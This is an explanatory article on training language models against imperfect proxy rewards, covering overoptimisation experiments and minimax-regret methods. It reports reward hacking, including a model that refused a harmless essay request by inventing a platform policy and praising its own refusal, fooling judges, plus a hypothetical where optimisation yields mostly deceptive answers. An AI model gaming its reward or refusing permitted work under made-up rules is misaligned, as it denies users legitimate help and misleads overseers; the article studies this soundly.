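# Robust policy optimisation against a proxy reward: minimising worst-case regret over plausible true rewards

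## Proxy rewards and what happens when they are optimised

Robust policy optimisation against a proxy reward is a group of methods for training or steering a language model with a score that its users know to be wrong in places. Developers can rarely obtain the score they would like to use at the scale that training requires. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief. Developers therefore use a stand-in that is easier to obtain, and ordinary training pushes it as high as it will go. The robust methods instead specify which true scores are plausible given the stand-in, then look for the policy whose largest loss under any of them is smallest. They build on ordinary training, so this section describes that first, along with the ways it fails.

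### Policies, reward models and judges

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but here it is simpler to treat a complete response as a single choice. For a prompt x, the responses y that the model could write within its maximum length form a finite but extremely long list, and the model gives each one a probability π(y | x). The rule that assigns these probabilities is called a *policy*. The *reference model*, written π₀, is the policy before optimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) develops its theory on the full list, but its algorithm uses only samples from it.

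The *true reward* r*(y) is how good a response y is by the standard that matters. The *proxy reward* r̂(y) is an easy-to-compute score used in its place.

One common proxy is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. To build one, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

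P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Because the formula uses only the gaps, adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

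The other common proxy is a *judge*, a language model prompted to score responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judge give each response a whole number from 0 to 9. Their prompt ranked precise execution of the user's instruction above helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and told the judge to treat any output crafted to win a high score as very poor. Because ten possible scores give a coarse signal, they trained on the expected score, which is the sum of each digit multiplied by the probability the judge gave it. Other judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

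### Best-of-N and KL-regularised training

The simplest way to use a proxy is *best-of-N*, which involves no training. The system draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger N optimises the proxy more strongly.

The alternative is to change the model itself, and here developers usually charge the new policy for moving away from the old one. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)): the average, over responses the new policy gives, of the log of how much more probable they have become. It is zero when the two policies are identical. KL-regularised training then seeks the policy that maximises

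E_π[r̂(y)] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and β is the *pressure*. A large β makes departures cheap.

This problem has an exact solution, the *exponential tilt* of the reference model:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r̂(y)) / Z

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Write out KL(π‖π_β) using this formula and it comes to KL(π‖π₀) − β E_π[r̂] + log Z. The training objective therefore equals (log Z − KL(π‖π_β))/β, and because a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments agree, π_β is the one best policy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, state the result in a more general form, for reward scores that need not be bounded.

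The score sits in an exponent, so optimisation pressure magnifies small differences in score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point about errors in reward learning. At β = 10, an erroneous gap of half a point between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 148.

The tilt is an idealisation, because real training adjusts shared weights in small steps and may not reach π_β. Choi and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning run, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs, and obtained about half the gain that the tilt predicts at the same KL divergence. Most of the theory still uses the tilt as its model of a trained policy.

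GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used training algorithm. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of responses from the current model (Liu and colleagues used eight) and scores each with the proxy. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable, and a clip limits how far any token's probability may move at once. GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss, whereas the older algorithm PPO subtracts it from the reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some developers omit the penalty.

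### Regret, and an example with two answers

*Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy chosen. For a reward function r,

Regret(π; r) = max_π′ E_π′[r(y)] − E_π[r(y)]

With a single prompt and no limit on the policy, the maximum is the reward of the best response on the list. Setting r = r* gives the regret people actually experience.

*KL-regularised regret* penalises both π and the policy it is compared with for their distance from the reference model π₀. It uses the objective J(π) = E_π[r*(y)] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀), which is maximised by π_r*, the exponential tilt of π₀ by the true reward. The regret of π is J(π_r*) − J(π), which equals KL(π‖π_r*)/β by the argument above. Plain regret compares π with a policy that always gives the best response, whereas KL-regularised regret compares it with the policy that the same training, at the same β, would have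 produced with the true reward.

Later sections will return to a small example adapted from a model that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse. A reference model gives a good answer 97% of the time and a bad one 3% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for the bad. The judge reverses this ranking, giving the good answer 0 and the bad answer +1.

On ordinary samples the judge looks fine. Averaged over what the reference model writes, it overstates the reward by only 0.06, and a reviewer who reads twenty answers has a better-than-even chance of meeting no bad one. Now train against the judge at β = 4. The tilt multiplies the bad answer's weight by e⁴, about 54.6, so its probability becomes

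0.03 × 54.6 / (0.97 + 0.03 × 54.6) ≈ 0.63

The *judge-optimised model*, meaning the original model tilted by the uncorrected judge's score, gives the bad answer about 63% of the time. Optimisation raised its average judge score from 0.03 to 0.63 and lowered its average true reward from −0.03 to −0.63. Plain regret is 0.63, compared with 0.03 for the model before optimisation. KL-regularised regret is about 1.01, compared with 0.02, because it also includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, here in the wrong direction. Best-of-N does the same damage because it returns a bad answer whenever one is among the N draws, which happens 63% of the time at N = 33.

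### What experiments have found

*Reward overoptimisation* occurs when a proxy score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Measuring it requires many true-reward labels, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the labels. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

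The gold score rose and then fell. It followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fixed the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores.

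The gold score will fall, rather than level off, only if the proxy's errors are something other than a constant offset or simple noise, such as errors concentrated on the responses that optimisation makes more likely, like the bad answer in the example. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere only shifts the whole curve up or down. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting on it would still increase the true reward at every step, though by less than the proxy indicated.

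The average agreement between a proxy and the true reward is a poor guide to such errors. Choi and colleagues find that for gentle optimisation to a KL divergence of K, the gain in human ratings is roughly A√K + B·K. A comes from the ordinary covariance between proxy and ratings. B depends on how good the items at the extremes of the proxy's range really are, so two proxies with the same correlation can lead to different curves. The formula covers only small K and does not predict a collapse.

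Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the attainable gold score slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, under both best-of-N and the exponential tilt. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M fits about as well.

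The other possible remedy is a better judge, and the most instructive test of this is a study by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. They used its scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as judges, some that score immediately and some that reason first. Each judge then provided the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold standard scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

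With the non-reasoning judges, most of the trained models reached the maximum mark of 9 from their own judge, and every one of them did badly under the gold standard by the end. Judges of up to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline without preventing it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The judges' agreement with the gold standard beforehand would not have revealed which was which:

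| Judge in the study by Liu and colleagues | Agreement with gold standard (100 = perfect) | Gold score of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, given rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the gold standard's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
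| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse requests. When asked for a short essay on habits and success, it refused, invented a platform policy that forbade essays, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 outputs inspected followed this pattern. The gold-standard judge gave such outputs high marks even after several attempts to warn it about the trick. GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, also rated them highly, and the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The gold standard was itself a proxy, and training against a judge that closely imitated it taught the model to exploit its flaws.

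Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards, then checked the results against three frontier judges from different companies. They measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three frontier judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%, which is much lower but still means that roughly one in six new credits was undeserved.

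The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, but it worked poorly in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was no better with the penalty than without. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and overoptimisation appeared at every one. The penalty discourages distance from the reference model regardless of where the proxy is wrong. In the two-answer example, lowering β from 4 to 1 cuts the bad answers from 63% to about 8%, but no positive β brings them below the reference model's 3%.

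## Worst-case regret and worst-case value as rules for choosing

Unlike a KL penalty, robust rules account for where the proxy might be wrong. They use an *uncertainty set* U, the reward functions that could plausibly be the true one. U usually includes the proxy, and the next section covers how developers choose its other members. Here U is given, and the problem is to choose a policy when any member of U might be the true reward.

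### Three rules and an example

The ordinary rule uses only the proxy:

max_π E_π[r̂(y)]

It gives the best result if the proxy is right and no protection if it is wrong.

The *worst-case value* rule, or *maximin*, judges each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member of U:

max_π min_{r∈U} E_π[r(y)]

Maximising worst-case value protects against a low reward in absolute terms. Whichever reward in U, the set of plausible true rewards, is the true one, the policy's expected reward cannot fall below its worst-case value.

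The *minimax regret* rule judges each policy by its largest shortfall from the best policy:

min_π max_{r∈U} [max_π′ E_π′[r(y)] − E_π[r(y)]]

The comparison policy π′ is the best one for a given r, so it changes as r changes. Minimising worst-case regret protects against missing a much better policy. If a policy's largest regret is 2, no other policy would have beaten it by more than 2, whichever reward function in U is the true one.

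Suppose a system must give one of three responses, and U has two members: the proxy and one alternative.

| Response | Reward if proxy is right | Reward under alternative | Worst-case value | Regret if proxy is right | Regret under alternative | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One third A, two thirds B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

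Among the single responses, the proxy rule selects A, worst-case value selects C and minimax regret selects B. B is close to the best response under both rewards, though it is the best under neither. C guarantees a reward of 5, but it loses half the available reward if the proxy is right.

Worst-case value also depends on where each reward function's zero is set, which preference data cannot determine because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards. If we subtract 10 from each reward in the first column, A, B and C are worth 0, −3 and −5 when the proxy is right. The predicted preferences and regrets all stay the same, but worst-case value now selects A.

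In the shifted example, every reward in one column lies below every reward in the other. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that in this situation, John Milnor's standard axioms for maximin, from 1954, no longer rule out completely ignoring the bad states. Anyone using worst-case value therefore needs a common zero for all the rewards in U, such as the score of a fixed baseline.

### Why mixing helps

The policy in the last row of the table gives A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time. Its largest regret is 2, lower than that of any single response. Mixing helps because A and B do badly under different rewards, only one of which is true. A's worst regret is 4, under the alternative, and B's is 3, under the proxy. If the proxy is right, the mixture's regret is (0 + 2 × 3)/3 = 2, and under the alternative it is (4 + 2 × 1)/3 = 2. Giving A more often would raise the regret under the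 alternative, and giving B more often would raise it under the proxy.

A standard way to check that no other mixture does better is to treat the choice as a game against Nature, which picks a probability distribution over the possible truths to make the chooser's regret large. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that, at an equilibrium of this game, the minimax policy also has the highest expected reward under Nature's distribution, known as the *least favourable prior*. In the example, this prior gives each reward a probability of one half, so A and B both average 5.5 and C averages 5. The same argument applies to worst-case value, where C is the best choice on average only if the proxy has at most one chance in three of being right.

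These implied odds are a useful check on either rule, although they come from the calculation and need not match anyone's beliefs. Lim and Park suggest asking, once the data are in, whether it is reasonable to act as if the odds were true. A developer who is 80% sure of the proxy would expect 8.2 from A and 7.0 from the mixture, so hedging with the mixture would lower the expected value by 1.2.

The hedge also works only on average. Under the alternative, a user who receives A still loses 4. An average is often the right measure for a language model, because it answers many people and already samples its responses, but it is less suitable for a single high-stakes answer.

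### From Savage to reward elicitation

Minimax regret comes from statistics. Abraham Wald treated statistical problems as decisions made without knowing the true state of the world, and proposed minimising the largest expected loss. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how Leonard Savage reworked this idea in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Savage defined the loss from an act as its regret, and distinguished this from defining loss as negative income. With negative income, Wald's rule means maximising worst-case value, and Savage found no serious justification for using it that way.

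Savage objected that choosing by worst-case value can make evidence useless. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, finds that this commonly happens when a planner uses trial data to choose between two treatments. If each treatment could have any success rate from 0 to 1, the worst case is always that both treatments fail every time. Every way of using the data then has a worst-case value of 0, and so does ignoring it, so the rule ranks them all equally.

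Regret is zero in that state because nothing better was available, so only states where the treatments differ matter. With equal numbers of patients on each treatment, the minimax-regret rule is to choose the treatment that did better in the trial. Manski reports that with 145 patients per treatment, the largest regret is 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a conventional hypothesis test.

Savage never fully adopted the rule. His 1954 book treated it as a fallback for cases where beliefs are too vague to express as probabilities, and by 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure.

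*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied minimax regret to uncertain rewards. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice. In each state, an agent takes an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state. People find it hard to put exact numbers on these rewards, so Regan and Boutilier gave each state–action pair a range of possible rewards. Their program then asked whether a particular reward was at least the midpoint of its range, and each yes-or-no answer halved that range.

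They compared minimax regret with maximin as the rule for choosing a policy after each answer, and paired each rule with two ways of choosing the next question. The first was to ask about the reward with the widest remaining range. The second, the "current solution" method, gave more weight to state–action pairs that the current policy visited often. For minimax regret, it also used the policy that would beat the current one by the most.

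The first test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The experimenters knew the true rewards, so they could measure *true regret*, the actual loss compared with the best policy. Minimax regret beat maximin on this measure by a wide margin. With the current-solution questions, it found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained, with the ranges still at 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% when every question was about the widest range.

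The second test involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. True regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions under minimax regret. Those questions covered 12% of the state–action pairs, compared with just over 68% for maximin with the same questioning method.

Part of this advantage came from better questions. After the earliest stages, minimax regret achieved a higher worst-case value than maximin, even though maximin optimises that value, because minimax regret's questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered. The experiment therefore supports regret more strongly as a way to select questions than as a rule for choosing when no more questions are possible. The simulated user answered every question correctly. Minimax regret also took more computation than maximin, and solving it exactly was practical only for small problems.

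A robust rule might be unnecessary if people could answer enough questions about their preferences. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues tested this approach on the allocation of donor hearts in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). They asked each participant roughly 40 questions to learn the weights on outcomes such as waiting-list deaths and equity, then optimised a policy for the combined weights. The policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The method requires the score to be a weighted sum of known outcomes. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such structure, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. There is no agreed list of outcomes for judging the quality of free-form text,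 so some uncertainty is likely to remain.

### Options that nobody picks

The main objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose the example also includes a response D, worth 0 if the proxy is right and 10 under the alternative. The best available reward under the alternative rises from 5 to 10, so the largest regrets become 9 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 10 for D. The choice among single responses moves from B to C, although the rewards for B and C have not changed. The other two rules still select A and C respectively.

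Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Minimax regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding or removing an option should not change the choice among the others. As a result, no fixed ranking of options can represent the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three of four actions but, once one of those three is removed, strictly prefers one of the other two.

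*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. In the original example, adding a response worth 20 if the proxy is right and −10 under the alternative makes A the minimax-regret choice.

Randomising changes the example, but an option that is never chosen can still affect the choice. With D available, the best mixture picks B about 77% of the time and D about 23%, so D is now sometimes chosen. If D is worth only 5.5 under the alternative, the best mixture never includes D, yet making D available still lowers A's share from one third to one quarter.

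Savage replied that minimax regret is a compromise within a group whose members disagree about the true state, a view that suits feedback from many people. On Giocoli's account, a new option can reasonably change the compromise because some members may prefer it. In the example, people who believe the alternative can now argue for D. B used to leave them 1 short of their best option and now leaves them 6 short.

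Manski replies that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes people worse off. If the minimax-regret choice is unique, it is not dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well under every reward and better under at least one. Amartya Sen likewise argued in 1993 that such axioms cannot be judged without the context of the decision.

Adding an option changes the existing regrets only if it raises the best reward attainable under some r, because the available options enter the formula only through that maximum. *Maximin Safety* (2015) connects this property to the decoy effect, in which shoppers change their choice after seeing an extra product that is plainly worse than one already on offer. Adding such a product would not change a choice made by minimax regret.

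Maximin can reverse the order of two options when each is mixed in equal proportion with the same third option, which violates the *independence* axiom. By worst-case value, an option worth (3, 3) beats one worth (10, 0). Mixing each half and half with an option worth (0, 10) gives (1.5, 6.5) and (5, 5), so the second now beats the first. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes this violation, and that minimax regret satisfies a version of the axiom in which the whole set of options is mixed.

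These replies are convincing when the problem fixes the options. They are weaker when someone can add options to steer the result, or when the available options depend on chance. They are therefore weaker for a system that draws N candidates at random and measures regret only among them, because its ranking of two candidates can depend on which others it drew.

The objection takes a different form when the comparison includes every policy a model could adopt, as it does for Wang and colleagues. The options are then all the responses within the maximum length, so D is already among them and cannot be added. They also include vast numbers of meaningless strings, each of which matters if some reward in U makes it the best response. As the uncertainty set grows, the solution that Wang and colleagues derive approaches a uniform distribution over all these responses, including the meaningless ones.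 The practical question is then whether U contains rewards that no sensible person would consider.

KL-regularised regret reduces the influence of such strings on the choice unless training is strong enough to reach them, because it compares the policy with one that the same training could have produced. That comparison policy achieves an objective value of (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(β r(y))]. Suppose every response is worth 0 except one, which is worth 10 and has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model. This response raises the objective value by about 0.00002 at β = 1, but by about 4.8 at β = 4, because training that strong would make the response common.

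### When a floor matters more than a missed gain

Regret counts a missed gain of 5 and an avoidable loss of 5 as equally bad, but in many settings they are not. If a reward below 5 means a patient receives a dangerous instruction, C is the only safe response in the original example. The mixture of A and B would give an unsafe answer every time under the alternative.

One reply is that the reward should already reflect how serious the harm is. Subtracting a further 100 from every reward below 5 makes A and B worth −99 and −96 under the alternative. Minimax regret then also selects C among single responses. But if mixing is allowed, its best mixture still gives A about 4.6% of the time, because it balances the small chance of disaster against the reward that C would forgo if the proxy is right. Worst-case value selects C every time.

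The two-answer example from the previous section shows the same difference in a trained model. Let U contain just the judge's score (+1 for the bad answer) and the true reward (−1), and set β = 4, with the KL penalty included in every rule:

| Rule | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| Maximise the judge's score | 63% |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 12% |
| Maximise worst-case improvement over the reference model | 3% |
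| Maximise worst-case value | 0.06% |

Minimax regret removes most of the damage but still produces four times as many bad answers as the reference model, because it also allows for the possibility that the judge is right. Worst-case value does best here partly because the pessimistic reward is the true one. If the judge had been right, worst-case value would have almost eliminated the better answer. Wang and colleagues prefer regret for this kind of reason. Worst-case value can ignore the proxy's ranking even when that ranking is correct, as a later theorem makes precise.

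The third rule in the table measures the worst case relative to a baseline, which also removes the problem of the arbitrary zero. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study it in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* for decisions such as who should receive job training, where the data leave the size of the benefit uncertain. With no training as the baseline, the rule assigns training only if the lowest plausible outcome with it exceeds the highest plausible outcome without it. Suppose the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to +3. The baseline rule withholds training because the effect could be negative. Minimax regret, if it must give a single answer, provides training, because providing it could do at most 1 unit of harm, while withholding it could forgo a benefit of up to 3.

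Jin and colleagues find the baseline rule more conservative than worst-case value in their setting. The baseline rule makes no change until the evidence rules out harm. This caution makes sense when the existing model already performs acceptably and its mistakes are hard to reverse. When the existing model is unsafe, a guarantee of doing no worse is too weak, and the rule must guarantee an absolute minimum instead.

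## Sets of plausible true rewards

The robust rules protect against every reward function in the uncertainty set U but no others, so building U means deciding which mistakes the proxy could plausibly make. Researchers build U from the comparisons used to train a reward model, from the size of the proxy's errors, or from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

### Rewards consistent with the comparisons

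The comparisons used to fit a reward model also show where it is uncertain. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, turn this information into a set. They treat the responses to a prompt as points on a graph and link responses i and j with a weight N_ij, the number of times annotators compared them. The graph Laplacian L is a matrix that encodes these links. For any list of errors u, with one entry per response,

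uᵀLu = Σ_{i<j} N_ij (u_i − u_j)²

The set contains every reward r whose errors u = r − r̂ keep this sum below a limit R². The sum counts an error in the gap between two responses once for every comparison between them, so the set allows only small errors in the gaps between responses that annotators compared often.

Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C 4 times. The gap between A and B can then be wrong by at most 0.1R, and the gap between B and C by at most 0.5R. Annotators never compared A with C directly, but they compared both with B, which limits the error in the gap between A and C to 0.51R.

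Ahmed and colleagues prove that this set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − ε if

R² = (C/γ²)(n + log(1/ε))

Here n is the number of responses, C is a constant, and γ measures how informative a comparison is when the two rewards are as far apart as possible. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is about 0.105. If they lie between −3 and 3, it is about 0.0025, which makes R about 43 times larger. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices provide little information about the exact gap.

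For training, Ahmed and colleagues replace this set with a separate interval for each response, |r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ κ(y). They calculate κ(y) from R and the Laplacian, and in the example it is 0.18R for A, 0.17R for B and 0.34R for C. The intervals are simpler but lose information about pairs. They allow A's proxy reward to be 0.18R too low while B's is 0.17R too high, an error of 0.35R in a gap that the comparisons had limited to 0.1R.

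The theorem requires a chain of comparisons between every pair of responses. Free-form text does not meet this condition, because annotators see only a tiny share of the possible responses. In their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues instead used an ambiguity score based on how strongly the model itself preferred one response to another.

A set of this kind covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors in the annotators' judgement. If annotators consistently prefer confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers, collecting more comparisons shrinks the set around the wrong reward.

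### Balls around the proxy

A more direct approach limits how far the true scores may lie from the proxy's, whatever the cause. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues use the set

U = {r : ‖r − r̂‖_p ≤ δ}

The choice of p determines which measure of error the budget δ limits. With p = 1 (the ℓ1 norm), δ limits the total error over all responses, Σ|r(y) − r̂(y)|. With p = ∞ (the sup-norm), it limits the largest error on any single response.

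A sup-norm ball allows the proxy to be wrong by up to δ everywhere at once. Under the worst-case value rule, the least favourable reward lowers every score by δ, so all policies lose the same amount and the rule selects the same policy as maximising the proxy would.

A sup-norm ball does affect the minimax-regret policy. The reward function that causes the most regret adds δ to the proxy reward for one response that the policy neglects and subtracts δ from the reward for every other response, which changes the gap between them by 2δ. Wang and colleagues prove that, for plain regret, the policy is the same as with an ℓ1 ball of radius 2δ, where the worst reward function changes the reward for only one response, by the full 2δ.

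An ℓ1 ball suits a proxy that is badly wrong about a few responses and right about the rest, but it is a poor fit for small, widespread errors. If a proxy is wrong by 0.01 on each of a million responses, the total error is 10,000. A ball large enough to include the true reward then also includes a reward that values a single response at 10,000 more than its proxy score. Wang and colleagues therefore scale their budget with the number of responses, and their default corresponds to an average error of 2.5 per response.

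Another way around this problem is to average the errors under a named distribution μ, which need not treat all responses equally. The limit can apply to the mean absolute error or the mean squared error:

E_μ|r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ δ  or  E_μ[(r(y) − r̂(y))²] ≤ M²

If the error is 0.01 on every response, the mean absolute error is now 0.01, however long the list. Wang and colleagues suggest that μ could be the distribution of responses in the reward model's training data. The limit is then strict on responses that are common under μ and loose on the rest. With M = 0.35, the reward for a response with a one-in-a-million probability under μ could be wrong by as much as 350.

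Dandapanthula and colleagues use a version of the squared-error set to choose which outputs to label. They take μ to be the judge-optimised model, measure the variance of the errors so that a constant offset has no effect, and cap the difference between the largest and smallest error at S. They acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify that the true reward lies in such a set.

### Distributions of rewards

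People disagree about what makes a good response, so a distribution P of reward functions, one for each user, may describe the true reward better than a single function. Wang and colleagues define their uncertainty set over such distributions. They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The set contains every P within δ of a distribution in which all users agree with the proxy.

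This set reduces to the ball described above. A policy's average reward over all users equals its reward under the users' mean reward function r̄, because both calculations are averages and their order does not matter. The only remaining question is which mean rewards are possible, and Wang and colleagues answer it in two steps:

- The mean cannot move further than the users do on average, so ‖r̄ − r̂‖_p ≤ δ for every P in the set.
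- Every reward r in that ball is the mean of some P in the set, because moving all users from r̂ to r covers a distance of at most δ.

The Wasserstein set therefore gives the same policy as a ball around r̂, and setting its size requires the same data. It also gives minorities no extra protection. If half the users value a response at +5 and half at −5, the rule treats it the same as a response that everyone values at 0.

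### Rewards correlated with the proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that balls with a fixed limit on each error do not fit many real cases. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving, but cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, so the proxy's error had no natural limit.

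Laidlaw and colleagues instead require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. For a language model that gives one complete response, the condition is

E_π₀[ ((r̂(y) − m̂)/σ̂) · ((r*(y) − m*)/σ*) ] = c, with c > 0

where m̂ and m* are the average proxy and true rewards under the reference model π₀, and σ̂ and σ* are their standard deviations. In this framework, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

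They tested the definition on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small grid world and a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward. The median true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380 in the traffic simulator, and from 16.4 to 9.2 for the language model, whose true reward came from a larger reward model.

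Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the definition into an uncertainty set. They fix the mean m and standard deviation v of the true reward under π₀ and include every reward whose correlation with the proxy is c. Each member can be written as

r = m + v(c·z + √(1 − c²)·e)

where z is the proxy rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and e is any function that also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z under π₀. The proxy's mistakes are in e, which gets more weight as c falls. To allow any correlation of at least c, a developer would combine the sets for all values from c to 1.

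The judge in the two-answer example fails this test because it ranks the two answers in the wrong order, which makes its correlation with the true reward −1. But a judge that passes can still be dangerous. Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer 50% of the time, a good one 49.9% and a deceptive one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and +5. The correlation is 0.82, yet training against this judge at β = 4 makes more than 99.99% of answers deceptive.

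The correlation set can include this true reward because the set weights the error on each response by how often the reference model gives that response. It therefore allows large errors on rare responses. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that it places no limit on errors for responses the reference model never gives.

Estimating c requires true-reward labels on samples from the reference model, and the estimate is unreliable when the proxy's errors are rare. A sample of 100 answers from the example has a 90% chance of containing no deceptive ones. If it contains none, the measured correlation will be 1, and a set built with c = 1 would exclude the true reward.

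### Setting the size

A set can fail by being too small or too large. The two-answer example shows both failures, using plain regret and an ℓ1 ball of radius δ around the judge. The judge scores the bad answer 1 point above the good one, so the bad answer's true lead within the set ranges from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. Its actual lead is −1. The minimax-regret policy always gives the bad answer when δ is 1 or less. For larger δ, it gives the bad answer with probability (1 + δ)/(2δ), which makes its largest regret the same whether the true reward favours the bad answer or the good one.

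| Budget δ | Plausible lead of the bad answer | Share of bad answers | Largest regret within the set | Actual regret | Regret if the judge had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 to 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −9 to 11 | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | −99 to 101 | 50.5% | 50 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

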